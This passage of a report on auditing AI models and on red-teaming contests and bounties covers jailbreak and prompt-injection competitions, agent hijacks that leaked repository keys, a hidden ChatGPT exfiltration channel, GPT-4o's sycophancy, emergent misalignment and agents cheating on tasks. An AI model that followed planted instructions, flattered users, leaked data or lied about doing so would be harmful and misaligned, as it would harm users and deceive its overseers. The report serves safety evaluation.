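The manipulation task represents a developer who cheats by secretly returning the classifier's result for a different input from the one the auditor sent, chosen to reverse the answer while keeping a similar level of confidence. When the probe received only the final yes or no, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. On average, adding the score behind the answer raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together,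 these brought the average to about 0.69, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

In this experiment, more data couldn't make up for an auditor's lack of access, because the outputs alone didn't show whether the developer had substituted them. Outside testers can also send the same inputs from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those the developer gives its official auditors, an option the experiment didn't include.

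The level curves for all three tasks show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect somewhat worse results. The two classifier tasks also used programs with only five inputs, which are much simpler than a language model.

### Why the results differ

Access to a model's hidden layers was very useful for detecting lies but helped the agent in AuditBench little. In one study, ordinary chat succeeded in about a third of runs. In another, direct questions revealed a secret loyalty only when the auditor already knew the politician's name. These results differ mostly because the auditors had different tasks.

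| Study | What the auditor knew | How the auditor searched | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The model has a hidden behaviour | An agent chose its own questions | One right guess in ten |
| Lamerton and Roger | Five levels, up to a full description | Fixed prompts and automated chats | The harmful behaviour or a full admission |
| Cywiński and colleagues | The type of secret | One exchange plus a tool's output | One guess, or five for the encoded instruction |
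| *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* | Labelled examples of the fault | A trained probe | A score close to the truth |

The probe was trained on labelled examples of a fault and then had to recognise it, whereas the agent in AuditBench had to work out what the fault was. Access to activations helps a lot with recognition, because the probe can learn from the labels which patterns matter. It helps less when an auditor doesn't know what to look for and has thousands of patterns without labels. The probes' poor results on new kinds of lies fit this explanation. They had access to the same layers as before, but what they had learned no longer matched the fault.

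The targets also differ in how easy they are to find. An auditor can spot a model that flatters every user from its first reply, but a general audit may never uncover a secret loyalty with a narrow trigger, however the auditor obtains the model's text. Cywiński and colleagues also told their auditor what type of secret to look for, which makes the search much shorter because a secret such as the user's gender has only two possible answers.

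So a developer could help outside testers without giving them more access to the model, by telling them which behaviours it is worried about. Bounties with a fixed set of questions already do this for jailbreaks. This wouldn't help testers find faults the developer doesn't suspect, which is where outsiders would be most valuable.

### From automated auditors to paid hunters

Black-box tools performed best in AuditBench, but this doesn't show that a public API is enough. The top three tools need prefilling, raw text completion or the ability to make a model write the user's message, and a public API may offer none of these. The ordinary-chat agent, a better stand-in for a bounty hunter on such an API, succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Special controls and helper models together raised that rate by 16 to 23 percentage points.

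A developer could offer these controls to vetted testers without revealing weights or activations. This would give testers less access than white-box auditing does, but in AuditBench the controls helped auditors more. Offering them would still carry some risk, because prefilling can also weaken refusals. A programme that tests live safeguards would need to keep this access separate, because getting past the safeguards with these controls wouldn't show that an ordinary customer could do the same.

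None of the four studies tested a paid human crowd. The 16 runs on each model are a little like a crowd, but one made up of copies of a single tester, who all tend to try the same things. If the chance of success really is one in 16, as it was for the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, 16 such testers would have about a 64% chance of finding the behaviour at least once:

1 − (15/16)¹⁶ ≈ 0.64

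A varied crowd of people might do better than an agent, since one of them may have a reason to ask about AI laws. It might also do worse, because people get bored. The experiments don't provide an estimate either way.

A developer would also have to work out which of the crowd's guesses were right. Sixteen runs produce 160 guesses about one model. AuditBench avoided this problem by giving the right answer to the AI model that graded the guesses. A developer wouldn't know the answer, so its staff would have to test the guesses one by one or pay only for those that came with a convincing transcript.

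## What public competitions and open bounties have found

Unlike the controlled experiments, public competitions can show what large numbers of people do when they are paid to find faults in models that developers release. They are weaker as experiments because nobody knows how many faults there were to find and every entrant usually has the same access.

### DEF CON 2024: one bad answer or a pattern

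In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI let visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, test its Open Language Model (OLMo) for two days. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the organisers' side. The 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

Participants tested claims in OLMo's model card, a document in which a developer states what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims no model could meet. To win money, a participant had to show, with supporting evidence, that OLMo failed to meet one of these claims and that the failure mattered. Most participants used a web page to enter prompts and read replies. The software logged every prompt and reply, so nobody could submit only the failures.

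Most participants looked for a prompt that would get past the safeguards, as hackers usually do. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the report gave only one example of a known kind of failure. If a developer claims that its filter stops 95% of harmful requests, one harmful reply is consistent with that claim, but 30 harmful replies to 100 typical harmful requests would refute it.

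This frustrated people, so on the first day the judges split the reward, paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. The small reward kept people participating, but it also brought in a large number of jailbreaks, because participants could mass-produce them and collect $50 for each. At the end of that day, the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and accepted them only as evidence of a general failure.

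The judges rejected one security engineer's first single-prompt jailbreaks, then paid for some under the $50 tier, then changed the rule and annoyed him again. After several conversations with them, he learned to show a systematic failure and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. His case suggests that some of what looks like a lack of skill among testers is unfamiliarity with what counts as evidence, and that a developer can fix this by talking to them. Testers who submit through a web form and get a standard rejection have less chance to learn.

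The judges also discovered a fault in their own set-up. When OLMo's safeguard classifier, WildGuard, flagged a prompt, the software sent the prompt back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow. The organisers had expected a guaranteed refusal. The fault made jailbreaks easier, and many of the reports reflected it directly or indirectly. Participants could see the harmful replies but not the setting that helped to cause them, so only the organisers could identify it. Participants still deserve some of the credit, because the judges found the setting while working through their reports.

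Another winning approach used ordinary chat, with no jailbreak, to expose a fault in what the developer had promised. A participant with a background in policy research noticed that OLMo's model card could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed that OLMo gave such advice readily and sometimes made it up. The Allen Institute changed the card to rule out that use. Other OLMo documents already ruled it out, but participants hadn't received them.

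### A month of attacks on 22 models

Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI systems and runs a public competition site called the Arena, held a much larger event from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to make AI agents misbehave in 44 specified ways, such as leaking confidential records or using a tool for a forbidden purpose. They chatted with the agents or planted text in material the agents would read. The tools were simulated, and the models' names were hidden until the end. An automated judge gave quick verdicts, and the UK government's AI Security Institute reviewed appeals.

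Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times. Every model failed on each of the 44 behaviours at least once, so the useful comparison is how often each model failed.

| Model | Chats | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98,403 | 1,819 | 1.85% |
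| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92,425 | 2,259 | 2.44% |
| OpenAI o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| OpenAI o1 | 80,895 | 2,073 | 2.56% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 94,850 | 2,446 | 2.58% |
| Command R | 103,121 | 3,833 | 3.72% |
| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 63,831 | 3,029 | 4.75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
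| Pixtral Large | 65,599 | 4,084 | 6.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

Another seven models, with rates from 2.99% to 4.64%, stayed anonymous at their developers' request. The public therefore can't use a third of the ranking, but the sponsoring developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, received the full set of attacks.

Across all 22 models, attacks succeeded in 3.5% of chats. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the same event, gives an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of chats. Measured by session, attacks planted in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, and direct attacks by the user succeeded 5.7% of the time. Comparing percentages from different contests is therefore of little use unless the reader knows what the organisers counted.

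Large differences in the table are probably real. Llama 3.3 70B failed more than four times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet over tens of thousands of chats, and entrants didn't know which model they were attacking. Small differences are less reliable than you would expect from so many chats, because a few persistent people can supply thousands of similar attempts, and a model added late, as o3 was, faced attackers who had already practised on the others.

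The organisers then chose 4,700 of the better attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the contest. A single attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts brought most models close to 100%. So a low success rate in the contest mostly reflects the many failed attempts people make before finding an attack that works, which others can then reuse with little effort.

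### Hijacking an agent without the user noticing

Gray Swan's next large study, published in March 2026, set a harder task. Attackers had to hijack an agent through something it read, such as an email or a code file, without the agent's final reply giving the user any hint that something had gone wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and a $40,000 prize pool.

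Participants could chat with an agent as often as they liked before submitting an attack for judging. After the removal of exact duplicates there were 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. That is 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions. The researchers rank models by chats:

| Model | Success rate per chat |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
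| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

The other eight models fell between the extremes, with OpenAI's GPT-5 models towards the safer end. Attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the ranking and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Capability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but Gemini failed nearly twice as often.

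Entrants had more information than a real attacker would. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They also faced weaker defences, because the organisers asked developers to switch off the filters some normally run on their APIs. Most of the models also had their reasoning turned off. These choices make the comparison between models fairer, but the rates don't apply to the products customers use.

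Each attack also got only one trial per model. When the researchers reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, many failed on the model they had first beaten. For the more robust models, at least half worked again. Many of these prize-winning attacks might therefore have missed the 50% threshold in OpenAI's safety bounty.

The second run produced a finding that a single developer could hardly have made alone. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Reports of flaws in the strongest model would therefore warn other developers of possible flaws in their own, but bounty reports usually stay with the company that paid for them.

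### What happened to the data

Developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything. The public got the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that developers are meant to train defences on their share, and that the other attacks are held back to keep the test useful for later models.

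CAISI argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests are most useful where models already resist fixed, published attacks, because human attackers adapt to their target. The agency plans to use the data to improve its own security tests.

Gray Swan also uses the attacks commercially. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, the company trains two products on Arena data: Shade, which attacks AI systems automatically, and Cygnal, which blocks harmful inputs and outputs. One developer known to have used Shade is Reflection, which hired Gray Swan to test its first open-weight model, Beam, before releasing it in late 2026. Through Shade's training data, Arena participants who had never seen Beam contributed to its testing. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attacker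 that made up to 200 attempts on each scenario. It found a working attack in fewer than half of the scenarios on biological and chemical weapons, and in most of the others, which covered cyberattacks, manipulation, general harmful content and prompt injection.

Gray Swan names the organisations that received attacks but doesn't say what they changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 8,648 successful attacks led to a fix.

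### The 2026 rounds and the bounty on production agents

Gray Swan had planned to repeat the prompt-injection contest every quarter, but the rounds came more often. Reflection lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 tests, including one on prompt injection that was informed by this work. The company now counts more than 23,000 red-teamers in the Arena. The launch announcement gives success rates only for a different problem, agents that cheat on their tasks. Five recent Anthropic and OpenAI models cheated between 0.7% and 9.5% of the time.

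Beam was also included in a three-week public bounty on prompt injection against production agent harnesses, the software that runs an agent in a finished product and connects it to its tools. Reflection sponsored the event with other developers and calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. Reflection's report appeared while the bounty was still running and doesn't include any findings from it. The results should be more informative about products than the March 2026 results, because attacks have to work on software that people use. How much more informative depends on whether the sponsors left their filters and monitoring on, which Reflection doesn't specify.

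### Anthropic's classifiers before an invited group and the public

In August 2024, Anthropic opened a bounty for invited participants to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that would make a Claude model answer all of ten prohibited questions. Prototype classifiers screened the conversations. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over about two months, by Anthropic's count, but none of them found a universal jailbreak.

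From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration in which anyone could attack a newer version by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

Participants in the open demonstration succeeded where the invited testers had failed, but the two events differed in several other ways, any of which could account for the different result. The prototype classifiers had refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic retuned the newer version to refuse fewer. The demonstration also had eight questions instead of ten, all on one subject, and Anthropic offered prize money only after it had begun.

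Chance could account for it too. Suppose both groups were equally good, both systems were equally strong, and a universal jailbreak turned up on average once in every 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be:

e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 0.44

So the invited group would find nothing almost half the time. The two events show only that a universal jailbreak of the newer system existed, that one week of public testing through an ordinary chat window was enough to find it, and that 3,000 hours of testing without finding one had been weak evidence about the next version.

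### A contest in which entrants held the model

OpenAI tried a different design in August 2025, offering $500,000 in prizes through Kaggle, a data-science competition site, for problems found in gpt-oss-20b. It had just published the weights of this language model, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. Each team could submit up to five previously unreported problems. The suggested topics included several that API bounties mostly leave out: deception, sabotage, hidden motives and deliberately poor performance on tests.

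A team could read the model's raw reasoning, examine its activations, train it further or just talk to it. Entries had to include example conversations that the judges could reproduce, so a finding from inside the model still had to show up in its replies. A prize for a report on deception is therefore evidence that deeper access helps only if the team needed the weights to find or confirm the problem. DEF CON is a reason for some caution, because most of the accepted reports there came from people typing prompts into a web page, even though the Allen Institute publishes OLMo's weights too. Those testers had two days, and the event gave them few tools for anything else.

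The Kaggle contest shows that a developer can pay for reports on deception and hidden motives without first reducing those topics to a fixed list of questions. Judges can compare a few hundred written reports for novelty and severity, which a triage team handling a continuous stream can't do. OpenAI could risk giving testers full access because it had already released the weights to everyone. That release also meant it couldn't fix the copies people had downloaded, so the findings could mainly help with later models.

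### How many people are in the crowd

The number of entrants overstates how many people do most of the work. In the prompt-injection contest, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, averaging nearly 4,800 chats each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414. In the 2025 agent challenge, 161 of almost 2,000 participants won money. The top ten won $53,712 of the $171,800, or 31%, about the same share as the security engineer won at DEF CON.

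Five people tied for first place in the agent challenge with 924 different successes each. There were 21 models and 44 behaviours, which multiply to 924, so the five may have succeeded at nearly every behaviour on every model. The prizes then depended on speed. When targets are this easy, a contest's results are more useful for comparing models than for comparing attackers.

The concentration doesn't justify limiting entry to 50 invited people, because organisers would have to guess in advance who would find the most widely reusable attacks. One participant in the prompt-injection contest contributed all 63 versions of an attack that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other widely reusable attacks also came from one person each. Open entry is partly a low-cost way to find such people, and Gray Swan uses it that way. The top ten in 2025 won fast-tracked job interviews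 at the company and at the UK AI Security Institute.

Public competitions are cheap because they pay testers little. The prize pool works out at $2.76 per successful attack for the agent challenge and $4.63 for the prompt-injection contest. Forbes describes a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who started for fun and earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. Someone who depended on the income would probably look elsewhere, so these crowds lean towards people with steady jobs and spare time. They may be less likely to include people with other expertise, such as a nurse who would notice bad medical advice.

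Many of the successes are also near-copies. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded attack counted again. They sorted everything people had tried into 27 general strategies. An experiment with automated attackers suggests that this repetition matters for defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers ran two attack programs against the same small model, collecting 7,132 working attacks with one and 4,282 with the other. They retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions with new attacks. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other. The same pattern appeared in three of four comparisons. The researchers think that the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in new words.

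This result is a reason for organisers to pay for new kinds of attack rather than for the number of successes, though the test covered only forty tasks and people may vary their attacks more than programs do. The agent challenge partly rewarded new kinds of attack by awarding prizes to the first person to beat each model in a given way.

Gray Swan's ties to AI developers are another reason for some caution about the rankings. According to Forbes, it sells services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all of which had models in its contests, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Anthropic proposed the prompt-injection contest, and its models did best. Hiding the models' names protects the results from biased attackers, but the choice of scenarios could still happen to suit one developer's training.

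### Whether the developer already knew

A sponsor who receives 8,648 successful attacks may have seen most of them before. Gray Swan wrote in 2025 that large public contests give "signal that internal testing alone often misses", but it published no comparison with any developer's internal results. The clearest statement from a developer is in the DEF CON paper, several of whose authors worked on OLMo's safety. They write that participants found a group of jailbreaks the safety programme hadn't accounted for, but they don't say how many there were or how serious they were. OLMo's safety team also had far less money than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

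OpenAI has come closest to directly comparing insiders with a crowd. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports on GPT-Red, an internal model that OpenAI trains to attack its other models. On a copy of the prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios it hadn't trained on, while the human participants had succeeded in only a small share of them.

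The humans were at a disadvantage. GPT-5.1 joined the contest late, and the human attackers had 12 other models to attack for a share of $40,000. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that kind. But this disadvantage may not matter to a developer deciding where to spend its money. If an internal program can find most prompt injections of this type, a crowd searching for more of them adds less than it did in 2025.

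An early version of GPT-Red discovered a technique that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. What looks like the same technique had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies in the prompt-injection contest, and the paper on the 2025 agent challenge had already listed it among the common ones. So outsiders were using it by the spring of 2025, and OpenAI, as a sponsor of that challenge, was entitled to the data. Either OpenAI's staff already knew of the technique and hadn't managed to fix the weakness it exploited, or the outsiders' reports hadn't reached the people who could. In both cases the difficulty was in getting the weakness fixed, and more reports of the same kind would have done little to help.

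A developer could test with little effort whether contestants find weaknesses it doesn't already know about. Before a contest opened, it would give a neutral judge, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a sealed list of the weaknesses it knew about and the results of its own attacks on the same scenarios. Afterwards, the judge would publish how many of the weaknesses contestants found were missing from the list, without describing any of them.

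## Problems that outsiders found in released systems and developers had missed

Outsiders who have not entered a contest also find problems in released products while using them, studying them or looking for bugs. Journalists may then report that the developer missed the problem, which can mean any of four things.

| What happened inside the company | Record that would establish it | What an outside report adds |
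|---|---|---|
| Staff never tested for the problem | A test plan that leaves it out | New knowledge |
| Staff tested for it but didn't see it | Clean results from a relevant test | A better test |
| Staff saw it but judged it minor | A dated note and the decision that followed | Evidence of how much harm it does |
| Staff knew about it but hadn't repaired it | A dated entry older than the outside report | Perhaps a faster repair |

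All four look the same from outside, because in each case someone reports a fault and the company responds. Telling them apart requires dated records that developers rarely publish. Even a dated record can mislead if it is too general. A company that wrote years ago that agents may follow planted instructions could truthfully call almost any new hijack a known issue.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

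OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of one failure. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

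The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links OpenAI's reversal of the update to complaints from ordinary users of the chat app. No bounty was involved, since OpenAI's safety bounty opened to the public almost a year later.

Before the launch, the model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

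This episode fits three of the four meanings of "missed". The formal tests didn't cover sycophancy, the user trial didn't reveal it, and a few testers sensed a problem that managers judged too minor to delay the launch.

A bigger trial might not have helped, and would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. OpenAI judged the trial by patterns of use, side-by-side preferences, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also added these ratings as a training signal for the update, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to please the people who rate it will tend to do well in a trial that relies on similar ratings.

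The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, so they could miss the harm that a sycophantic model can do to someone who has asked for nothing improper.

After the reversal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when trial results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before release, which would involve outsiders earlier, but as users giving feedback rather than as paid testers. OpenAI made these promises a week after the failure, so they are evidence of what it thought had gone wrong, but not of how well the new process works.

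### A narrow lesson that spread

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research organisation, found a stranger problem by accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the team was studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. It fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests, each followed by insecure code that wasn't marked as unsafe. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's weights, so the researchers trained it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers.

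As expected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code. When the researchers asked for ratings from 1 to 100, it gave the security of that code a 15 and its own alignment, meaning how well it fits human values, a 40. To check this, they asked for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. It produced statements that AI should enslave humans, or suggestions of dangerous activities, only when they moved on to harmless questions, such as what it wished for or what to do when bored. A tester who had tried only prohibited requests might have concluded that the model was safe.

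The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48. Without the extra training, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the two rates differ because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour, but fixed the 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves on questions of this general kind.

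Probably nobody at OpenAI had tested for the effect before Betley and colleagues reported it. OpenAI credits them with the discovery, though it hasn't published records of what its staff knew beforehand. Before publishing, Betley's team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising.

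Quanta's account doesn't mention a bounty, and it is hard to see which one would have paid for this finding. The team began with a research question and had no particular fault in mind. It also needed access to train the model, because the behaviour was almost absent before that training. If OpenAI had offered only a chat interface, the team could still have found the effect in open models, but it couldn't have shown that the effect occurs in GPT-4o.

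#### What OpenAI could add from inside

OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect within four months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They got similar results with a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, and when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers.

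They also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare 2.1 million features of its activations before and after the harmful training. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active, then raised and lowered them to see which changed the model's behaviour. Ten had a strong effect. The most important responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that the harmful training had also weakened other features, and that strengthening some of these could make the models behave well again.

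OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that further training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced one model's measured misalignment to zero. The company suggested monitoring the features during training as an early warning, but it didn't announce a change to its fine-tuning service.

The two teams' results fit the access each had. Outsiders who had an unusual question and could use a training service discovered the effect, and insiders who could see the activations found a likely mechanism. Having the activations from the start might have saved the outsiders little time on this problem, because they had no reason to look for a malicious persona.

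#### How far the problem extends

Emergent misalignment mainly matters to businesses that fine-tune a model for their own use. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, trained through OpenAI's API, and in two open models of 235 and 397 billion parameters. This fits the idea that large models are more susceptible.

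Schreiber and Goldstein also found that most models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment with better training practice.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. The models looked aligned under standard questions but misbehaved when a system prompt set up a coding task, and did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. A business that tested its fine-tuned model only with the standard questions would record a clean result for a faulty model. Stopping training early would be no safer if the business used the same questions to decide when to stop.

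### One attack on three coding agents

In 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University published an attack that hijacks AI agents used in software projects. It worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three run on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, and they read comments and titles that strangers can write. Guan planted instructions in such text, and the agents followed them and revealed the project's passwords and keys. He needed only the ability to post text that the agents would read, without any special access to the models.

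All three companies confirmed the problem and paid a bounty for it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Guan reported it to Anthropic in October 2025 through the company's bounty page on HackerOne. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal more sensitive data, and he confirmed that it could. In November the company raised the problem's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the other payments as $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub. The three payments totaled $1,937, so money probably wasn't the main attraction.

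GitHub first dismissed Guan's report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid for it in March 2026 and classed the problem as a known limitation of the design. Its staff surely knew that planted instructions can mislead an agent, but if they couldn't reproduce Guan's attack, they probably didn't know that it got past their defences. His report may have added a working example of a familiar weakness, which is less than a discovery but still useful for deciding how urgent a repair is.

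The repairs were narrow. Google added warnings to its agent's system prompt, and Anthropic blocked one of the tools the attack had used. Guan told SecurityWeek that the method would still work in principle on Anthropic's agent if an attacker changed the wording, though he hadn't tried to defeat the fix completely. He blames the design, in which an agent reads strangers' text while holding powerful tools and secret keys. On that view, fixing the problem would require each company to give its agent fewer tools, which would also make the agent less useful. The bounties brought in a serious report that the companies accepted, but they didn't lead the companies to change the design.

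Guan also tested whether one attack works on competing companies' products, which a company's own team might not do. When it works on three of them, the cause is more likely to be a shared way of building agents than one team's mistake.

### A leak that OpenAI had already identified

*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), by the security company Check Point, shows that a single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT secretly send a user's later messages and uploaded files to an outsider. One sentence in the paper, however, makes this a less clear case of a problem the developer had missed. A user might paste in such a prompt after reading online that it improves the chatbot's answers, or an attacker could build it into a custom version of ChatGPT. Check Point demonstrated this with a "personal doctor" that sent away a patient's name and medical assessment, then answered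 "no" when the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere.

Check Point reported the leak to OpenAI, which replied that it had already identified the underlying problem internally. OpenAI finished fixing it on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March without mentioning a bounty.

If its statement is accurate, OpenAI already knew about the leak and hadn't yet fixed it. But Check Point doesn't give the date of its own report or of OpenAI's discovery. OpenAI may have found the leak a day or six months before the report, and the report may or may not have sped up the fix. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing both dates, which wouldn't help attackers.

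### Where outsiders have an advantage

These cases depended on uses or questions that the developer's tests didn't cover well. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that it was seeing many more people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers can't find every critical flaw, particularly when people use a system in settings its designers hadn't considered. In an older example from 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce passages from its training data with a request so odd that few customers would have sent it.

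How long a test lasts can matter as much as its subject. In its first statement on GPT-4o, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person comparing two replies may reasonably prefer the warmer one. The harm is easier to see after the model has agreed with every plan for weeks, and neither a side-by-side comparison nor a bounty that requires a single prompt in a fresh chat would measure that.

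Even a billion ordinary conversations with GPT-4o might not have revealed emergent misalignment. Someone had to ask what else a model learns when it is trained to write bad code. Outside researchers are free to pursue such questions because they have no product to launch. Bounty hunters have less reason to, since months of work may lead to a dull answer that earns no bounty.

Having many users helps because they run into more rare failures and can describe in words the reactions that a trial reduces to an average. Some people in OpenAI's trial may well have found the new model cloying, but the company judged the trial by aggregate measures, which a few uneasy users would hardly affect.

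Developers can get some of this benefit without outside reports. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search real conversations for user responses that suggest a model has done something wrong. OpenAI's premise is that some failures appear only in the full range of real use. Outsiders don't have access to those conversations. If the method works well, developers will need fewer outside reports of faults that users notice and react to. It would be less useful for detecting a leak like the one Check Point found, which gave the user nothing to react to.

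### The cases that never become public

Published cases are a biased sample, because successful outsiders are easier to find in the public record than the many who tried and failed. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on twenty harmless datasets and finds nothing odd will probably not write it up. Bounty hunters usually don't publish reports that turn out to be duplicates, though Check Point did. Journalists also prefer striking results, so a model that praises Hitler gets more attention than one that gives slightly worse tax advice.

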